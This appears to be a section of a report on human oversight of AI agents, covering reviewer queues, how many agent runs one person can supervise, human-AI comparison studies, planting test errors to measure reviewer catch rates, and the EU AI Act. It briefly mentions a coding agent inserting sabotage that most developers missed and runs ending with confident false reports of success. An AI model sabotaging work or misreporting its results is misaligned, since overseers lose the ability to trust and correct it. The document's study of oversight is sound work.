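Four of five runs would be working at any time if none had to wait, but random timing reduces that to an average of 3.2. Going from five runs to eight adds less than one working run and more than doubles the wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, that limit allows four runs.

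### Why a small increase in requests can double the wait

The same thing happens when many runs pause for one reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for a queue with random arrivals:

Average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up, and c measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). The first factor causes the trouble. It is 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Suppose reviews average three minutes and vary enough that c is 1:

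| Reviewer's time taken up | Requests per hour | Average wait | Runs waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 80% | 16 | 12 minutes | 3.2 |
| 90% | 18 | 27 minutes | 8.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes | 18 |

Increasing the load from 18 to 19 requests an hour doubles the wait. Reviewers can't save idle minutes for the next rush, so a reviewer who is nearly always busy takes a long time to clear a backlog. If requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them, the queue grows without limit.

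Long waits make approvals more likely to be out of date, and some runs reach their deadline before a reviewer responds. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, gives the example of purchase orders of €50,000 or more, which the software refuses if nobody answers within ten minutes. If each order took three minutes to review and orders arrived fast enough to fill 80% of one reviewer's time, about 12% would expire before the reviewer opened them.

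A long queue can also reduce the share of errors a reviewer catches. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that even a perfectly rational reviewer should skip more items when the queue is long, because each minute spent on one delays all the others. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, so the reviewer should check only drafts with at least a 33% chance of error, up from 11%, even though there are more errors to find.

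Missed errors have to be repaired later, which takes an unpredictable amount of time. In another of their examples, AI drafts reduce the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks need long repairs. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without.

### Shortening the queue

Suppose a clerk gets 18 requests an hour, each taking three minutes on average. The formula and its extensions give these waits:

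| Remedy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 27 minutes |
| Combine two questions into one five-minute visit | 15 minutes, plus the wait for the second question |
| Review the most costly tenth first | 3 minutes for those, 30 for the rest |
| Give every review exactly three minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Share one queue with a second, equally busy clerk | 13 minutes |

Batching helps because the clerk has to catch up on the run only once, which takes one of the three minutes in this example. It can also raise fan-out. If an agent works for 24 minutes and then asks two questions in a five-minute visit, the fan-out is 24/5 + 1 = 5.8 instead of 5. Batching works only for questions that can wait.

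Ranking requests by expected loss doesn't reduce the clerk's work, but the most important tenth wait 24 minutes less and the others only about three minutes more. The ranking has to use the right measure, though. Olsen and Goodrich compare the problem to that of a guard watching many security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard can miss a fast intruder. If it shows the camera with the most movement, it fills with waving trees during a storm. Similarly, if the shop ranked runs by how long they had been stuck, a run that nobody could fix would stay at the top. A maximum wait would keep low-ranked requests from being ignored.

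Giving every review the same length halves the wait, because no long review holds up the others. However, the clerk would have to cut short the most complicated cases, which may contain the most errors. The shop could instead have the clerk open the queue only at fixed times, such as every two hours. Requests would then wait an hour on average before the clerk starts, which may be fine for overnight work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a limit on total review time, such as 100 hours a week across all of an institution's examiners. This protects the examiners, but the backlog can still grow unless the institution has another way to handle the excess.

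With a shared queue, no clerk sits idle while a request waits for someone else. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) describe this benefit as proven when the workers are identical and the customers need similar service. Third Bit's *Pooled vs. Separate Queues* (2026) reports that waits often fall by half or more at moderate workloads. But a shared queue may send a run to a clerk who has never seen it. In the example, the benefit would disappear if this added just nine seconds to the average review. Sharing suits short questions that any clerk can answer, while a long run should usually stay with one person.

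Agents can also send fewer requests by planning with the rules in mind, so that fewer of the actions they propose need review. *SARC* suggests that this can help an overloaded queue more than hiring. On these numbers, though, hiring a second clerk cuts the wait to under a minute, while halving the requests cuts it to 2.5 minutes without adding a salary.

The queue's length could also affect when an agent asks. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a shared pool of human experts in which the cost of delay rises with the queue. Suppose a wrong payment costs $200 and asking costs the shop $3. The agent should pay a refund without asking if it is at least 98.5% likely to be due. If a long queue adds $10 to the cost of asking, that threshold falls to 93.5%.

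### Where the robot model fits poorly

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but a longer run usually leaves more to review. Suppose each visit takes one minute to get oriented, plus ten seconds for every minute the agent has worked:

| Time between visits | Fan-out if a review always takes 3 minutes | Fan-out if review time grows with the run |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 21 | 6.5 |
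| 4 hours | 81 | 6.9 |

Fan-out in the last column never exceeds 7, however long the agent can work alone. Reading everything the agents write would be far slower. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. Better agents will therefore raise fan-out much less than their longer runs suggest, unless people can also check the results faster.

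Switching between tasks is also harder. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume similar robots doing independent tasks, but a manager may go from a refund to a website repair to a supplier's contract. Each switch is more disruptive than an ordinary interruption because the manager also has to recall a different set of rules. Olsen and Goodrich thought that getting back into context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, regardless of the robot's abilities. Agents working on the same project can also interfere with each other. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping changes had taken longer than doing the tasks one after another.

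Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may appear to be making good progress while heading into a dead end. This is a bigger problem with language models, because a run can finish with a confident report of success. The person then assumes the neglect time is long, even though the run went wrong after two minutes. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

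Language-model runs are easier to supervise than aircraft in one way, because a paused run can wait overnight. If nobody needs the results soon, a person can start far more runs than the fan-out. The limit is then how many reviews they can finish in a day.

### Developers with several coding agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organisation who often ran several coding sessions at once. Most used two to four sessions, and three was the most common number. Participants' highest counts ranged from three to eight, although one also described sending small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

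All 14 participants found coordinating and monitoring agents a burden. One said that switching between features left the brain "fried quickly", much like the fatigue in the "brain fry" survey. Another had forgotten what they told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Agents' questions and errors were among the events participants missed most often, so some agents sat idle until someone happened to look.

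ParallelPilot is designed to address this by planning which tasks can run at the same time, keeping summaries of each session and showing which agents need attention. In an experiment, 16 other developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work, had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for a similar set without it.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
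|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (rating out of 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (rating out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The 63% gain in speed is large, but the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from that of monitoring. It also doesn't show how many agents one person can handle at most. Two tasks changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so only about four agents could usefully work at once.

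Participants felt slightly more in control with the tool and thought their interventions worked better, but both differences could be due to chance. Nine of the 16 found the output equally easy to check with and without the tool. One noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work.

The participants also didn't have to review the code. The researchers checked that each completed task had produced the corresponding change, which is a much lower standard than deciding whether the code is safe to use. If each task had needed a five-minute review, all six would have taken half an hour, longer than the participants had for the whole job.

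## Testing whether the person improves the result

Developers in the ParallelPilot experiment finished more tasks with the tool, but nobody measured whether their supervision made the code better. Measuring that requires comparing the model alone, the person alone, and both together on the same kind of task. The test also has to count the person's time, because a small gain in accuracy can take hours.

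### The three-way comparison

Suppose the kitchen shop tries all three on old refund requests where it knows the right decision. A wrong decision costs $200, and a clerk's time costs 50 cents a minute.

| Arrangement | Right decisions | Clerk's minutes per request | Cost of errors and time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 90% | 5 | $22.50 |
| Clerk and model | 93% | 3 | $15.50 |
| Model alone | 95% | 0 | $10.00 |

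The model does better alone than with the clerk. In every 100 requests, the clerk corrects one of the model's five errors but overrules it on three requests that it had right. A company that compared only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that the combination works, because the clerk is faster and more accurate with the model than without it. When the model is good, beating the person alone is a very weak test, because a clerk who accepted every suggestion unread would contribute nothing and still score 95%, five points better than working alone.

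Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If the one error the clerk corrects is a $3,000 oven refund, and the three mistakes the clerk introduces cost $40 each in goodwill, the clerk saves $2,880 per 100 requests for $150 of working time. The shop should keep that clerk even though the share of right decisions falls.

The shop should assign requests to the three arrangements at random, and no clerk should see the same request twice. The recorded minutes should include time spent catching up on the run, answering the model's questions and repairing mistakes later.

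### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured all three arrangements. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

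| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Both together against the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Both together against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If results follow a bell curve, +0.64 means that the average result from a person working with AI is better than about 74% of the results from people alone. At −0.23, the average result from the two together is better than only about 41% of the results from whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. People sometimes misquote this finding. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise it as human-AI teams doing worse than either alone, but on average the teams did better than people alone.

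Much depends on who is better at the task. In the 2024 review, adding the AI to a stronger person gave a gain of 0.46 over the person, while adding a person to a stronger AI gave a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
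| Classify pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Some researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If that's right, a reviewer who improves one model's results can make a better model's results worse, so a company should repeat the test when it changes models.

The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the pair did slightly better (+0.19). The difference between the two types is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks could be zero, because only 34 results were of that kind. Vaccaro and colleagues think that in creation tasks the person can supply the idea while the AI does the routine parts, whereas in most decision experiments both do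 the whole job and the person then picks an answer. Approving a payment is a decision in this sense, and rewriting a plan is closer to creation.

The 2024 review covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it mostly concerns systems that classify or predict, not agents that act. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The method may also slightly overstate the loss. When the person and the AI are about equally good, chance determines which scores higher, and the review compares the combination with that lucky score.

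The 2026 review is much larger, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. But only 171 of those results, about 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether the person added anything. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces the average loss from 0.35 to 0.20. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the work, which the earlier review had too few experiments to establish. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably covers few of the newest agents.

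### Agents with real and simulated users

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on planning trips, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. Some agents worked alone, and others could exchange messages with a user. In the first experiment, GPT-4o played the user and had private information about what the user wanted. The table shows how well an agent, also running on GPT-4o, did alone and with this simulated user. Quality is scored from 0 to 1.

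| Task | Finished | Quality of finished work | Quality, counting unfinished work as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 87% → 74% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Related work | 96% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99% → 89% | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.39 |

Shao and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where scores on all three tasks are higher with a user. But the agent had only 30 steps, and it ran out before finishing more often when it worked with a user. The last column, which multiplies the other two, shows a clear gain only for related work. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives gains on travel and related work but not on data analysis.

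In the second experiment, 99 real people took part in 150 sessions with the GPT-4o agent. Every session produced a finished result, because people kept going until they had one. Users preferred the joint result to the agent's solo work in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the related-work sessions. With 50 sessions per task, the true rate for related work could plausibly be as low as 53%.

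These results favour involving the person, but they cover only part of the three-way comparison. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, and the preferences don't account for the user's time. The solo agent also received only the opening request and none of what the user mentioned later, so a fuller request would presumably have achieved part of the gain. Users may also have favoured work they had helped produce. The models are from 2024, and a current agent would leave less for the user to fix.

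The two experiments show that simulated users differ from real people. A quarter of the travel plans went unfinished with the simulated user and none with real people. But simulated users, like the one in the Magentic-UI experiment, never tire or skim as people do. They are more reliable for finding faults in the agent than for predicting how people will behave. Shao and colleagues sorted the failures into 26 types, and the types that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real ones too (a rank correlation of 0.80). A developer can use a simulated user to discover that an agent ignores messages, then bring in people to measure the catch rate and the minutes they spend.

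### Felt speed and measured speed

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

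| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

A task that took the developers 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, but they would have thought it took 80. They misjudged the total even though they had logged the time for each task themselves. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the result applies to experts working on familiar code with tools from early 2025.

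A second trial, which began in August 2025, gave estimates in the opposite direction. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because the developers who expected the most from AI often refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. A company that measures supervision has the same difficulty with timing, so it should record the minutes a person spends on a run separately from the time the run takes.

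The early slowdown probably no longer applies to current tools. Anthropic (2026) reports a preliminary METR finding that newer Claude models save more time than older ones, although the finding relies on Claude's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. But the gap between felt and measured speed is still a reason to distrust surveys. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the difference to AI making it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project doesn't much need.

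### Planting errors in live work

The shop can run the three-way comparison during normal work. The software saves the model's decision before a clerk sees it, which gives the result for the model alone. Clerks decide 20 practice requests a day without the model, and these give the result for the person alone, provided the software picks them at random. A careful second reviewer determines the right answers for a random sample.

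Errors are rare, however, so a random sample contains few of them. To measure the catch rate, the shop can plant some:

1. Take real errors from past runs and change the names, dates and amounts. Keep the same mix of easy and hard ones as in normal work.
2. Add about two a day to the 400 ordinary requests. This raises the error rate only from 5% to 5.5%. If errors became much more common, clerks would probably look harder than usual.
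3. Block the payment in software, so that approving a planted request pays nobody. Anthropic took the same precaution in its study of 1,053 testers.
4. After 20 working days, count how many of the 40 planted errors the clerks stopped.

If they stopped six, the catch rate is 6/40, or 15%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the plausible range:

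(*c* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *c* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *c* = 0.15 and *n* = 40, the range is 7% to 29%.

That range is precise enough for the shop to decide. Review breaks even at a catch rate of about 34%, so it loses money anywhere in the range, from about 43 cents per request at the top to $2.52 at the bottom. If the clerks had stopped 14 of the 40 errors, the range would have been 22% to 50%, and the test wouldn't have settled the question because that range includes the break-even rate. With 200 planted errors, the range for a 15% result would narrow to about 11% to 21%.

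The formula assumes that each planted error is a separate trial of the same skill. If one of four clerks made five of the six catches, 15% is not a good estimate for any of them, and the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Testing an improvement takes longer. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30%, the shop would need about 120 planted errors with the old screen and 120 with the new one. At two a day, that would take 120 working days. A small company can detect only large improvements this way, unless it tests clerks on old cases outside their normal work, though they may be more careful then.

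### Auditing approvals and timing reviews

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so an audit of approved requests serves as a check. The auditor starts from the customer's complaint and the order record, and decides the case before seeing what the model and the clerk decided.

Suppose clerks review 8,000 requests in a month and stop 220, of which 60 turn out to be wrong. An auditor examines 200 of the 7,780 approved requests and finds eight wrong, or 4%. At that rate, about 311 wrong refunds got through, so the clerks caught 60 of about 371 errors, or 16%. Because the auditor checked only a sample, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 27%. This estimate agrees with the catch rate from the planted errors. A large difference would probably have meant that the planted errors were unlike the real ones. The clerks also stopped 160 correct requests,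 a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

If an automatic screen passes some requests without a clerk, the audit should sample those as well, because nobody else looks at them.

To use review times as a sign of falling attention, the shop should group requests by something it can count beforehand, such as the number of documents, and compare the typical review time for each group. At five tokens a second, a 900-token case takes three minutes to read in full, so a typical time of 45 seconds would suggest that clerks read about a quarter of it. The shop could also compare how often clerks catch planted errors in simple and complicated cases to see whether the parts they skip matter.

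### Surveillance and recognisable tests

These tests measure people's work, often without their knowing which request is a test. If managers use the results to discipline staff, clerks have a reason to refuse anything doubtful, which raises the catch rate but delays honest customers. The figures are too uncertain to rank individuals. A clerk who stops one of ten planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate of 2% to 40%, and one who stops three of ten, 11% to 60%. The shop should tell clerks in advance that some requests are tests, report results for the whole team, and look first for causes of missed errors in the screen, the workload and the length of shifts.

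Clerks may also learn to recognise the planted requests, for example because the customer has no earlier orders or the tests always arrive just after lunch. They can then stop every planted error and still approve real errors. If the catch rate on planted errors rises but the audit shows no improvement, this may have happened. The shop can make the tests harder to recognise by using each case only once and varying when it appears. Clerks may also dismiss a strange but real request as a test, so the software should tell them soon after each decision whether the request was a test.

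### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to enable the people who oversee it to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for faults and unexpected results, and remain aware of automation bias. The *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quotes the remaining requirements, which are that overseers can interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

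The article doesn't apply yet. It was due to cover high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force that July, postponed it. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The stand-alone uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the products include medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review. The shop's software for screening job applicants is therefore probably high-risk, though its software for handling blender refunds probably isn't.

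These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, not how many errors they catch. A company could warn its reviewers about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they could still catch only 15% of errors. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at each decision. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since doctors trained in how AI works still followed its bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that by focusing on suppliers, the Act doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

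The stop button needs its own test. The shop could press it at random moments during trial runs and check afterwards that the order record matches what was paid. If the two don't match, the system hasn't halted in a safe state.
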